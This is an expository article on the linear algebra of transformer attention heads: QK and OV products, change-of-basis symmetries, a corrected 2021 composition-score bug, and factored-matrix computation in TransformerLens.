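# Low-Rank Factored Weights and the Freedom of Basis Inside Attention Heads

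## An attention head's four matrices and two products

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. An attention head is the component of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another, and a large model contains thousands of them. Each head stores four matrices of learned weights: a query matrix W_Q, a key matrix W_K, a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O. In the standard design, however, the head's behaviour depends on these matrices only through two products, W_Q^T W_K and W_O W_V. (The superscript T marks the transpose, in which rows and columns change places.)

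Infinitely many sets of four matrices have the same two products. Training produces one such set, but the model's outputs would be the same with any of the others. Pruning (deleting the least useful heads) and averaging the weights of two networks both work on the stored matrices, so they can give different results for models that behave identically. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the usual notation for the two products in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, though they credit earlier papers with much of the mathematics.

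### What a head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector of d_model numbers. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a result. In OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small, d_model is 768. A head works with shorter vectors of d_head = 64 numbers, so W_Q, W_K and W_V have 64 rows and 768 columns, and W_O has 768 rows and 64 columns.

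Let x be the residual vector at the position that receives information, and let y be the vector at a position that might supply it. The computation has five steps.

1. The head computes a query from the receiving position, q = W_Q x, and a key from each possible source, k = W_K y.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results, and divides by the square root of d_head. This gives one score per source.
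3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a language model that predicts the next token, only the current position and earlier ones take part.
4. The head computes a value from each source, v = W_V y, and averages the values using the softmax weights.
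5. It multiplies the average by W_O, which brings it back to 768 numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position.

Most models normalise the residual vector before passing it to a head. The algebra below is the same if x and y stand for the normalised vectors.

GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer. Textbooks usually describe their last step as stacking the 12 averaged value vectors into one vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, then multiplying it by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, one per head. Multiplying each head's vector by its own block and adding the 12 results gives the same answer as multiplying the stack by the whole matrix. The heads in a layer therefore run independently and their outputs add, so each head can be studied separately. Their order also doesn't matter, and *Toward Manifest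 Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) lists reordering the heads as a discrete symmetry, separate from the continuous ones inside each head.

### The QK matrix and the OV matrix

The two products appear as soon as the intermediate vectors drop out of the equations. Before the division by the square root of d_head, the score is

q^T k = (W_Q x)^T (W_K y) = x^T (W_Q^T W_K) y.

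The matrix in brackets is the QK matrix, W_QK. It is 768 × 768 and turns two residual vectors into one number. It need not be symmetric, so the score from x to y can differ from the score from y to x.

For the output, write a_j for the softmax weight on source j. The head adds W_O (a_1 W_V y_1 + a_2 W_V y_2 + ...) to the residual stream. Since each a_j is a plain number, W_O can move inside the sum:

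output = a_1 (W_O W_V) y_1 + a_2 (W_O W_V) y_2 + ...

The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, is also 768 by 768. It determines what a source position contributes once the head attends to it, while the QK matrix determines how strongly the head attends. Elhage and colleagues illustrate these separate roles with a thought experiment in which they run a model once, record all its softmax weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed. In their paper's attention-only models, ignoring normalisation, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens because the softmax was the only non-linear step.

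On this view, queries, keys and values are intermediate results in multiplying by two large matrices. McCormick (2025) quotes Elhage and colleagues on this point, then goes further and names the merged quantities instead, calling the vector W_O W_V y the "message" that a token will send if the head selects it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) also treats the two products as the canonical description of a head.

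The merged matrices are useful for reasoning about a head, but software runs the head with the four separate ones because that takes less computation. With W_QK, every score would need a dot product over 768 numbers, while the query and key need only 64. Elhage and colleagues call an implementation that multiplies by the merged matrices "horribly inefficient".

### Rank, singular values and the size of the products

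The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs. For example, a 768 by 768 matrix has rank two if its outputs fill a plane.

Every square matrix acts as a rotation (possibly with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The stretch factors are called singular values, and they are never negative. If one is zero, the matrix flattens that axis completely. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

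A vector v is an eigenvector of a square matrix, with eigenvalue λ, if multiplying v by the matrix gives λv. Eigenvalues can be negative or complex. If λ is real, the multiplication changes only the length or sign of v. Eigenvalues suit the OV matrix because its inputs and outputs are in the same space. A positive eigenvalue means that the head reads a direction and writes it back with the same sign. Elhage and colleagues extended the OV matrix to map input tokens to output tokens, and took mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign that a head copies text. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. They add that the measure is strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own probability.

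The Frobenius norm and the nuclear norm both measure a matrix's overall size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. A training penalty on the nuclear norm favours low rank because it shrinks small singular values at the same rate as large ones and can drive them to zero, whereas a penalty on the squared singular values has little effect on the small ones.

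Each of a head's two products has rank at most d_head. For any vector y, W_K y is a list of d_head numbers, and multiplying that list by W_Q^T gives a weighted sum of the d_head columns of W_Q^T. Every output of W_QK is therefore a combination of the same d_head vectors. The same argument applies to W_OV, with the columns of W_O in place of those of W_Q^T. In GPT-2 small, where d_head is 64, at least 704 of the 768 singular values of each product are exactly zero. Conversely, any 768 by 768 matrix of rank 64 or less splits into two such factors, so the design places no other restriction on either product. The rank limit has drawbacks when d_head is small.

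The ceiling on rank also lets the two factors take less storage than the full matrix. A full 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while W_Q and W_K together have 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304, a sixth as many. A large low-rank matrix kept as two thin ones, never multiplied out, is said to be in factored form. A 768 by 768 matrix of rank 64 has only 64 × (768 + 768 − 64) = 94,208 degrees of freedom, so even the factored form stores 4,096 more numbers than it needs. This surplus is 64 × 64, the number of entries in a d_head by d_head matrix.

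### Changing the head basis

The surplus corresponds to a specific operation. Choose any invertible d_head by d_head matrix M and replace the query and key matrices as follows:

W_Q becomes M^-T W_Q, and W_K becomes M W_K,

where M^-T is the transpose of the inverse of M. Every key changes from k to Mk, and every query changes in the opposite way. The product does not change, because

(M^-T W_Q)^T (M W_K) = W_Q^T M^-1 M W_K = W_Q^T W_K.

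Similarly, a grocery bill stays the same if the grocer counts eggs in dozens instead of singly and converts the price per egg to a price per dozen. Besides rescaling coordinates in this way, M can also mix them with one another.

Values and outputs have a freedom of their own. For any invertible d_head by d_head matrix N,

W_V becomes N W_V, and W_O becomes W_O N^-1,

and W_O N^-1 N W_V is again W_O W_V. The averaging in between does no harm, because it combines whole value vectors across positions and never treats one coordinate differently from another. Mohan (2026), in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions*, proves both statements as short lemmas, with the softmax and its scaling included. Where a model adds constant bias vectors to its queries and keys, the same matrices must multiply the biases as well, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) sets out.

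Each of these replacements is a change of head basis, also called a gauge transformation. M and N are independent, and every head has its own pair. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 144 × 2 × 4,096 = 1,179,648 continuous ways to change its weights without changing what it computes. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that, apart from reordering the heads, standard attention allows no other such changes if the matrices have full rank and the heads are distinct. Rotary position encoding, which many newer models use, restricts M but leaves N free, according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026).

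A head with d_model = 3 and d_head = 2 is small enough to check by hand. Let M have rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). Its inverse has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), so M^-T has rows (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5). The first row of the new W_Q is the same as before, and the second is −0.5 × (1, 0, 2) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The first row of the new W_K is the sum of the two old rows, and the second is twice the old second row. The table also shows the results for one pair of residual vectors, x = (1, 0, 1) and y = (1, 1, 1), in both versions, without the division by the square root of d_head.

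| | Original basis | After the change by M |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W_Q | (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 2), (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Rows of W_K | (1, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) | (1, 3, 1), (0, 4, 2) |
| Rows of W_Q^T W_K | (1, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1), (2, 4, 1) | (1, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1), (2, 4, 1) |
| Query of x | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Key of y | (2, 3) | (5, 6) |
| Score | 6 + 3 = 9 | 15 − 6 = 9 |

The product is a 3 by 3 matrix, but its third row is twice the first plus the second, so its rank is 2, as the bound requires. Its singular values are about 5.16, 1.16 and 0, and its eigenvalues are about 3.73, 0.27 and 0. Its Frobenius norm is about 5.29 and its nuclear norm about 6.32. These values are invariants, meaning they are the same in every head basis, because they depend only on the product. The size of a single factor can change with the basis. For example, the Frobenius norm of W_K goes from about 2.65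 in the original basis to about 5.57 after the change, although the head's behavior stays the same.

### Coordinates, subspaces and neurons

The last row of the table shows why a single key coordinate has no meaning of its own in this basic design. The second coordinate adds 3 to the score in the original basis and subtracts 6 after the change. If a researcher found that the second key coordinate was large on plural nouns, that would be a fact about the stored weights, and another head with the same behaviour need not share it. Elhage and colleagues make the general point using the term "privileged basis", which a vector has when the architecture encourages features of the data to align with individual coordinates. By their account, queries, keys, values and the residual stream have no privileged basis.

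Changing the basis does not change the set of directions that the head reads. In the example, the residual vector (1, −1, 2) produces the key (0, 0) in both bases, so adding any multiple of it to y changes neither the key nor the score. M can mix the rows of W_K, but the new rows still span the same plane in the three-dimensional residual space, and (1, −1, 2) is perpendicular to that plane. In GPT-2 small, the keys of one head depend only on a subspace of at most 64 dimensions out of 768. The subspaces that the queries and values read, and the one that W_O writes into, also have at most 64 dimensions and do not depend on the basis. These subspaces can therefore be compared meaningfully between heads. For example, two heads that write into subspaces with no overlap can add their outputs to the stream without interfering with each other. Individual directions can also be meaningful if they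 come from the product, such as the axes along which W_QK stretches its inputs. When the singular values of W_QK differ from one another, these axes are fixed up to sign, whatever basis the weights are stored in.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other main component of a transformer layer, allows fewer changes of basis. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each coordinate of the result separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each of the coordinates in the middle is a neuron. The two matrices would have the same freedom as W_V and W_O if the non-linear function weren't between them, but because it is, most changes of basis alter the output. Suppose the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU returns (1, 0). If we first apply the M from the example,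 the inputs become (0, −2), ReLU returns (0, 0), and multiplying by the inverse of M gives (0, 0), so the first neuron's signal is lost.

Activation functions allow only much simpler changes of basis. Mohan shows that rectifiers allow neurons to be reordered and each rescaled by a positive number. Theus and colleagues find that GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, allows only reordering. Neither operation mixes neurons, so a neuron remains an identifiable unit, unlike a key coordinate.

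The difference shows up in experiments. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of coordinates that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They searched first among the MLP's neurons, then among the coordinates of its output vector, which has already passed through the second matrix. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller. They hypothesize that the elementwise non-linearity is the reason, which fits the algebra.

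A privileged basis allows single coordinates to carry meaning but does not guarantee that they do. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues had little success understanding individual neurons, and much of the field turned to other units of analysis. Recent results are more favourable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, which raised its loss (a measure of prediction error) by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

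Heads have no small unit as natural as the neuron. A neuron writes along one direction, while a head can write along 64 or more. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives this high rank as one reason why heads are harder to visualise than neurons. Another is that each head combines a QK and an OV computation. The HeadVis tool traces features through both computations and projects heads onto low-rank components.

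Training can still create differences between coordinates that the architecture treats alike. The coordinates of the residual stream should be interchangeable by design, yet Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few of them take values up to 20 times larger than any other. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread examines this puzzle, and *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later traced the effect to the training algorithm. Of two identical 12-million-parameter models trained on the same simple stories, only the one trained with Adam developed extreme coordinates. Adam sets a separate step size for every weight, whereas stochastic gradient descent, which was used for the other model, has a single step size for all weights. Adam also adjusts W_Q and W_K entry by entry, so the coordinates of a trained head may well show regularities, even though no output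 of the model depends on them.

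## A bug in a 2021 study and how to compute with factored matrices

A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that already includes earlier heads' outputs, so heads can work in sequence. If they never did, according to *formalizing composition*, a network with N layers of H heads would be equivalent to a single layer of N × H heads, which doesn't seem to be the case in practice. Elhage and colleagues tried to measure how strongly one head feeds another, using only the weights of a small trained model, but a bug in their software produced wrong values for one diagram. The software moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other, which preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm.

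### How strongly one head feeds another

The model has two layers of 12 heads, with d_head = 64 and d_model = 768, and no MLPs. Here, head 1 is any first-layer head, with OV matrix OV_1, and head 2 is any second-layer head, with QK matrix QK_2 and OV matrix OV_2. When head 1 attends to a residual vector z, it adds OV_1 z, scaled by a softmax weight, to the residual stream. Head 2 can use this output in three ways.

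- In K-composition, head 2 computes a key from it. The vector then contributes x^T QK_2 OV_1 z to the attention score, so the matrix that matters is QK_2 OV_1.
- In Q-composition, head 2 computes a query from it, and the matrix that matters is QK_2^T OV_1.
- In V-composition, head 2 computes a value from it and passes the information on to another position. The matrix is OV_2 OV_1, and the pair acts like one "virtual attention head" with that product as its OV matrix.

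Elhage and colleagues scored each kind of composition by the Frobenius norm of the product, divided by the norms of its two parts. For K-composition the score is

||QK_2 OV_1||_F / (||QK_2||_F ||OV_1||_F).

The score is 0 if nothing head 1 writes affects head 2's keys. It cannot exceed 1, because the Frobenius norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms. Unrelated heads still score above zero. If the directions head 1 writes are randomly oriented relative to those head 2 reads, the expected square of the score is 1/d_model, which gives a typical score of about 0.036 here. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the average score they measured for random matrices of the same shapes.

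The only significant composition in the study's original diagram was K-composition from a single first-layer head. That head attends mostly to the previous token. The second-layer heads it feeds are induction heads, which continue repeated text. Suppose a text contains "black cat" and later "black" again. At the second "black", an induction head attends to "cat" and raises the probability that "cat" comes next. It can find "cat" because the previous-token head has already added information about "black" to the residual stream there. The induction head's key at "cat" picks up this information and matches the query from the second "black".

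### The factor at the wrong end

The numerator of the K-composition score is the norm of a product of four thin matrices, W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V, where the first two come from head 2 and the last two from head 1. The product is a 768 by 768 matrix. In a correction that Elhage and colleagues later added to their paper, Chris Olah traced the bug to a library the team had written to speed up work with such products. For traces and eigenvalues, the library could move a factor from one end of the product to the other and work with a much smaller matrix. It wrongly did the same for Frobenius norms. Olah suggests that whoever wrote the code may have applied the eigenvalue rule to singular values.

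To see which of these moves are valid, let A be any matrix with n rows and d columns, and B any matrix with d rows and n columns. The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The traces of AB and BA are equal because both are the sum of all products A_ij B_ji. The nonzero eigenvalues are equal too. If BA v = λv, then AB(Av) = A(BA v) = λ(Av), so Av is an eigenvector of AB with the same eigenvalue. (Av can't be zero, since that would make λ zero.)

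No such argument works for singular values. The singular values of AB are the square roots of the eigenvalues of (AB)^T AB, and replacing AB with BA generally changes those eigenvalues. The 3-dimensional head from the previous section is an example. Let A = W_Q^T, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and let B = W_K, with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1). Then AB is the head's QK matrix, and BA has rows (1, 1) and (2, 3).

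| | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 by 3 | 2 by 2 |
| Trace | 4 | 4 |
| Nonzero eigenvalues | 2 + √3 and 2 − √3 | 2 + √3 and 2 − √3 |
| Nonzero singular values | 5.16 and 1.16 | 3.86 and 0.26 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 28 | 15 |
| Squared Frobenius norm after the change of head basis by M | 28 | 26.25 |

With d_head = 1, W_Q = (1, 0) and W_K = (0, 1), AB has norm 1 but BA is zero, so the shortcut misses the norm entirely. With larger heads, BA can also have a larger norm than AB, so no correction factor would fix the shortcut.

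The last row of the table points to a deeper problem with the faulty norm, its dependence on the head basis. A change of head basis leaves AB unchanged but turns BA into M(BA)M^-1. This preserves the trace and eigenvalues, but generally changes the Frobenius norm unless M is a rotation or reflection. The mistaken composition scores also depend on the basis, so two models with identical behaviour could receive different scores. A simple test for any code that should measure what a head does is to multiply the stored factors by a random invertible M and its inverse, rerun the code, and check that the answer is the same.

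The library computed either ||W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T||_F or ||W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O||_F instead of ||W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V||_F. Both versions put head 1's W_V next to head 2's W_Q^T, although they belong at opposite ends of the product. The norm is therefore large only if head 2's keys read what head 1 writes and head 2's queries read the same directions as head 1's values. Induction heads meet both conditions because their queries read the same token information that the previous-token head has moved, so the faulty score was high for this kind of composition and low for others.

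### What the correction changed

The bug affected one diagram, but it changed the reading of the two-layer model. The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows more composition elsewhere. The main addition is that two of the induction heads draw on a second first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens, so Elhage and colleagues were wrong to state that significant composition came from only one first-layer head. The new connection fits their account of how induction heads work, since they had already described induction heads in other models that match more than one preceding token.

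Other evidence for the induction mechanism did not depend on the faulty norm. The team ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. They also examined the eigenvalues of the heads' QK and OV products extended to tokens. Moving a factor from one end of such a product to the other doesn't change its nonzero eigenvalues.

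V-composition had an independent test as well, which builds on the team's thought experiment with fixed softmax weights.

1. Run the model normally and save every head's softmax weights.
2. Run it again with those weights fixed. Save each head's output but add nothing to the residual stream, so that only the direct path from input token to prediction remains. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same softmax weights, adding the outputs saved in step 2 and saving the new ones. Each head now contributes only what it computed from the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. Record the loss.
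4. Repeat step 3 with the newly saved outputs, which allows paths through two heads. The further fall in loss is the contribution of V-composition.

That contribution was small. Because the test keeps the softmax weights fixed, it covers only V-composition and not Q- or K-composition, where the corrected diagram matters most.

### Computing without the full matrix

The failed shortcut was meant to deal with the size of the largest matrices in the 2021 paper, which have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, with one column of 768 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens. The matrix W_E^T W_QK W_E gives the attention score between every pair of tokens in a one-layer model, ignoring position. It has 2.5 billion entries but a rank of at most 64. A similar matrix for the OV matrix, W_U W_OV W_E, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, shows how attending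 to each token changes the score of every possible next token.

Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping such matrices in factored form whenever possible. Factored form saves memory only while the factors' shared inner dimension is less than half the width of the full matrix. A head with d_head = 64 is far below that limit. Carrel and Vorhaar (2022), in *Source code for low_rank_toolbox.matrices.low_rank_matrix*, define a warning for matrices that take more memory in factored form than in full.

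**Splitting a chain.** A long product needs a place to split it into two factors.

1. Write down the sizes along the chain. For the attention table they are 50,000, 768, 64, 768 and 50,000.
2. Find the smallest, here the 64 between W_Q^T and W_K.
3. Multiply everything to its left into A and everything to its right into B.

This gives A = W_E^T W_Q^T and B = W_K W_E. Computing each one takes 64 × 768 × 50,000 multiplications, or about 2.5 billion, and together they contain 6.4 million numbers.

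The order of multiplication also affects the amount of computation. In the composition chain W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V, multiplying W_K by W_O first takes 3.1 million multiplications and gives a 64 by 64 matrix. Multiplying that by W_V takes another 3.1 million, and W_Q^T can stay as the other factor. Building QK_2 and OV_1 in full and then multiplying them would take 528 million, 84 times as many as those two steps together.

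**Rows and entries.** The entry in row i and column j of AB is the dot product of row i of A with column j of B, which takes 64 multiplications. In the attention table, row i of A is the query of token i, and column j of B is the key of token j. Computing all of row i takes 3.2 million multiplications and is enough to find the tokens that token i attends to most. The full table would take 160 billion.

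**Eigenvalues.** Here the cyclic identity is the right tool.

1. Compute BA, a 64 by 64 matrix, for about 205 million multiplications.
2. Find its eigenvalues with a standard routine. They are eigenvalues of the full table, and the other 49,936 are zero.
3. For any eigenvector v of BA with a nonzero eigenvalue, compute Av to get the matching eigenvector of the table.

The computation in step 2 grows with the cube of the matrix's width, so running the same routine on the full table would take roughly 480 million times as much.

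**Singular values.** The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as U S V^T, where S is a diagonal matrix of singular values and U and V each have perpendicular columns of length one. For a factored matrix, two thin decompositions and a small one give the SVD of the whole product.

1. Decompose the thin factors separately: A = U_A S_A V_A^T and B = U_B S_B V_B^T.
2. Multiply the inner pieces into a 64 by 64 matrix, C = S_A V_A^T U_B S_B. The full product is now U_A C V_B^T.
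3. Decompose the small matrix: C = U_C S V_C^T. The numbers in S are the singular values of AB.
4. If the directions are needed as well, compute U = U_A U_C and V = V_B V_C.

The method works because U_A and V_B preserve lengths and angles, so all the stretching happens in C. Each step involving the 50,000-row factors takes a small multiple of 205 million multiplications.

**Frobenius norms.** The squared norm is trace((AB)^T AB) = trace(B^T A^T A B). Inside a trace, B^T may move from the front to the back, which gives

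||AB||_F² = trace((A^T A)(B B^T)).

Both brackets are d_head by d_head Gram matrices, which hold the dot products of a factor's columns or rows with one another. In the example, A^T A has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), and B B^T has rows (2, 2) and (2, 5). Since both are symmetric, the trace of their product is the sum of the products of matching entries, which gives the correct answer, 10 + 4 + 4 + 10 = 28. For the attention table, each Gram matrix takes about 205 million multiplications and the last step takes 4,096.

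The same pair of Gram matrices also gives the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of their product. In the example, the eigenvalues are 14 ± √160, so the singular values are 5.16 and 1.16. This method is less accurate than the SVD for small singular values because it squares them first. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a singular value below about 1/3,000 of the largest can be lost to rounding error. That hardly affects a norm, but it could distort a count of how many singular values matter, so the SVD is safer for counting them.

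For a composition score, let C = W_K W_O. The squared numerator is

trace((W_Q W_Q^T) C (W_V W_V^T) C^T).

Each head's Gram matrices need to be computed only once. The two-layer model has 144 pairs of a first-layer and a second-layer head, and computing C for all of them takes 453 million multiplications. Multiplying just one pair of full 768 by 768 matrices takes the same number, so a correct calculation never needed much compute.

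### The FactoredMatrix class

TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for studying the internals of language models, implements most of these methods in a class called FactoredMatrix. The class's source code, shown in *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025), is short enough to go through in full.

A FactoredMatrix object stores the two factors A and B. It records the outer sizes as ldim and rdim and the shared inner size as mdim. The factors can have extra leading dimensions for layers and heads, so one object can hold the QK matrices of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. At 32-bit precision, the factors take about 57 megabytes, while the full products would take 340 megabytes.

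| Property or method | Result | Method of computation |
|---|---|---|
| AB | The full product | Multiplies A by B |
| BA | The small reverse product, if ldim = rdim | Multiplies B by A |
| T | The transpose, still factored | Transposes both factors and swaps them |
| svd(), U, S, Vh | The singular value decomposition, or one part of it | Decomposes A, B and the small middle matrix, then keeps the result for reuse |
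| eigenvalues | The mdim eigenvalues of BA | Applies a standard routine to BA |
| norm() | The Frobenius norm | Takes the root of the sum of squared singular values |
| make_even() | An equivalent pair of factors | Gives each factor the square roots of the singular values |
| collapse_l(), collapse_r() | One thin matrix | Drops U on the left, or V on the right |
| get_corner() | The top-left corner, 3 by 3 by default | Multiplies only the rows and columns needed |

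The class computes eigenvalues from the reverse product and norms from the true singular values, which avoids the 2021 mistake. Computing a norm this way takes more work than the Gram formula, but almost no extra work if the user has already requested the SVD.

The class supports multiplication with Python's @ operator, and what it multiplies out depends on the other operand. With a vector x, it computes A(Bx) and returns an ordinary vector. With an ordinary matrix on the right, it compares rdim with mdim. If rdim is larger, it multiplies B by the new matrix and leaves A alone. Otherwise, it multiplies A by B and keeps the new matrix as the second factor. The rule for a matrix on the left is the mirror image. In both cases, the inner dimension of the factored result is the smaller of the two dimensions compared.

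To multiply two factored matrices, (A_1, B_1) and (A_2, B_2), the code applies this rule twice. For heads in GPT-2 small, it first forms B_1 A_2, which is 64 by 64. The intermediate object is then 64 columns wide, so the code multiplies A_1 by B_1 A_2 and keeps B_2 as the other factor. This takes the same 6.3 million multiplications as the careful ordering above and never forms a 768 by 768 matrix. To multiply a factored matrix by a plain number, the class scales A and leaves B unchanged.

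Indexing also preserves the factors. Selecting one row takes a row of A and all of B, and selecting one entry takes a row of A and a column of B. The result is another FactoredMatrix. For a single entry it is 1 by 1, and the user must call AB to get the number. Calling AB causes no problems at that size, but TransformerLens' developers warn in a comment that on a large object it takes a lot of computation and can use a lot of GPU memory. The code also has a misleading type annotation that gives the shape of BA as rdim by ldim, although the product is mdim by mdim.

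The make_even method in the table changes the head basis so that both Gram matrices equal the diagonal matrix of singular values, which balances the factors. In the example, the diagonal entries of both Gram matrices become 5.16 and 1.16. The collapse methods help compute norms of longer products, since removing U or V doesn't change lengths. For two factored matrices X and Y, ||XY||_F equals the Frobenius norm of the 64 by 64 product of collapse_l of X and collapse_r of Y.

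### The class in TransformerLens 3

In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a redesign of the library on 17 April 2026. Earlier versions rebuilt each supported model inside a common class, HookedTransformer. The new interface, TransformerBridge, wraps the original model from Hugging Face, the main public repository of model weights. It supported 48 architectures at release. HookedTransformer still works in the 3.x versions, but Larson plans to remove it in the next major version.

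After the change, TransformerLens still returns a model's QK and OV matrices as FactoredMatrix objects in the bridge's source code. The library uses row vectors, so its query, key, value and output matrices are the transposes of the ones used here. Its QK product is the same matrix, W_Q^T W_K, but its OV product is the transpose of W_O W_V. Transposing leaves the eigenvalues, singular values and norms unchanged but swaps the singular directions, so in the library's SVD of an OV matrix, U holds the directions that the head reads and V those that it writes.

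The bridge also has a function, all_composition_scores, that calculates Q-, K- or V-composition for every pair of heads and sets the score to zero unless the first head is in an earlier layer. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs that meet this condition. Some newer "hybrid" models replace attention with another mechanism in certain layers. For these models, the function includes only the attention layers and returns their original layer numbers, because the third set of scores may not belong to the model's third layer.

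A less visible change can alter a model's singular values and composition scores. GPT-2's layer normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before the residual stream reaches a head. HookedTransformer folded these gains into the neighbouring weights by default when it loaded a model, but the bridge leaves the weights as they are unless the user calls enable_compatibility_mode, as TransformerLens' migration guide explains. If D is the diagonal matrix of gains, folding turns W_Q^T W_K into D W_Q^T W_K D. Unlike a change of head basis, this alters the product, so the two defaults can give different results for the same model. Folded weights are better for composition scores because the gains act on head 1's output before it reaches head 2. Elhage and colleagues also fold the gains in their analysis.

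## The changes that leave GPT-2's heads unchanged

Changing the head basis and reordering the heads both leave an attention layer's output unchanged. For standard attention, proofs rule out any other such changes, apart from some special cases. If other changes were generally possible, two layers could behave identically with different QK and OV matrices, and comparing those matrices would be as unreliable as comparing the stored factors. GPT-2 uses standard attention, but its biases and layer normalisation allow some further changes that leave the output the same.

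### Two factorisations of the same matrix

Suppose two heads have the same QK matrix. Call the factors of one head W_Q and W_K and those of the other V_Q and V_K, and suppose that all four have rank d_head. Then exactly one change of head basis turns one pair into the other:

M = V_K W_K^T (W_K W_K^T)^-1.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

1. Since W_K has rank d_head, its Gram matrix W_K W_K^T is invertible. Let R = W_K^T (W_K W_K^T)^-1. Then W_K R is the identity matrix, and V_K R is M.
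2. Multiply both sides of W_Q^T W_K = V_Q^T V_K on the right by R. This gives W_Q^T = V_Q^T M.
3. The rank of a product never exceeds the rank of either factor. W_Q has rank d_head, so M does too, which makes M invertible, and V_Q = M^-T W_Q.
4. Put W_Q^T = V_Q^T M back into the original equation to get V_Q^T (M W_K − V_K) = 0. The columns of V_Q^T are independent, so the bracket is zero and V_K = M W_K.
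5. If another matrix N also satisfied V_K = N W_K, multiplying by R would give N = M.

In the 3-dimensional example from the first section, applying the formula to the two versions of W_K gives the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), which is the M that produced the second version. The same argument works for W_O and W_V.

The freedom of basis also gives the dimension of the set of d by d matrices with rank r. The two factors contain 2dr numbers, but r² of those only select a basis, which leaves 2dr − r². Counting the free entries of the matrix directly gives the same result. Suppose the top-left r by r block is invertible. Then the first r rows are independent, and every lower row is a combination of them. The first r entries of a lower row determine the combination, which determines the rest of the row. The free entries are therefore the r² in the block, the r(d − r) to its right and the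 r(d − r) below it, for a total of 2dr − r². In the example, d = 3 and r = 2, so eight entries are free. The last row begins with 2 and 4, so it must be twice the first row plus the second, and its last entry must be 1.

### Why equal outputs force equal products

It is harder to prove that two layers that compute the same function must have the same products. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* under two conditions: every QK and OV matrix has rank d_head, and no two heads in a layer have the same QK matrix. The layers can then differ only in the order of their heads and in the choice of M and N for each head. *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, a follow-up by Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), states the theorem without assuming that the layers have the same number of heads, since that follows from the other conditions.

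The proof uses very simple sequences as inputs to the layers. Let A_i be the QK matrix of head i, including the division by the square root of d_head, and let B_i be the head's OV matrix.

1. Put the heads of both layers into one large layer, with a minus sign on the OV matrices from the second. If the two layers agree on every input, the large layer always outputs zero. Where several heads have the same QK matrix, add up their OV matrices and treat them as one head. The aim is to show that every remaining B_i is zero.
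2. Take a sequence of L copies of a vector y followed by one x, and look at the output for x. Head i gives the copies of y a total softmax weight of w_i = L / (L + e^(x^T A_i (x − y))), and gives x the rest. The output is the sum over heads of B_i (x + w_i (y − x)), and it must be zero.
3. Set y = x. The output becomes the sum of all B_i multiplied by x. That is zero for every x, so the B_i add up to zero. For other choices of y, this leaves only the sum of w_i B_i (x − y), which must also be zero.
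4. Write z for x − y. The A_i all differ, so some x and z give a different number s_i = x^T A_i z for each head. Now multiply z by a number t and vary it. Each w_i follows its own S-shaped curve, L / (L + e^(t s_i)).
5. For a suitable L, these curves are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them cancels for all t unless every coefficient is zero. So B_i z is zero for each head separately. This holds for every z in a small region of the space, which is enough to make B_i zero.

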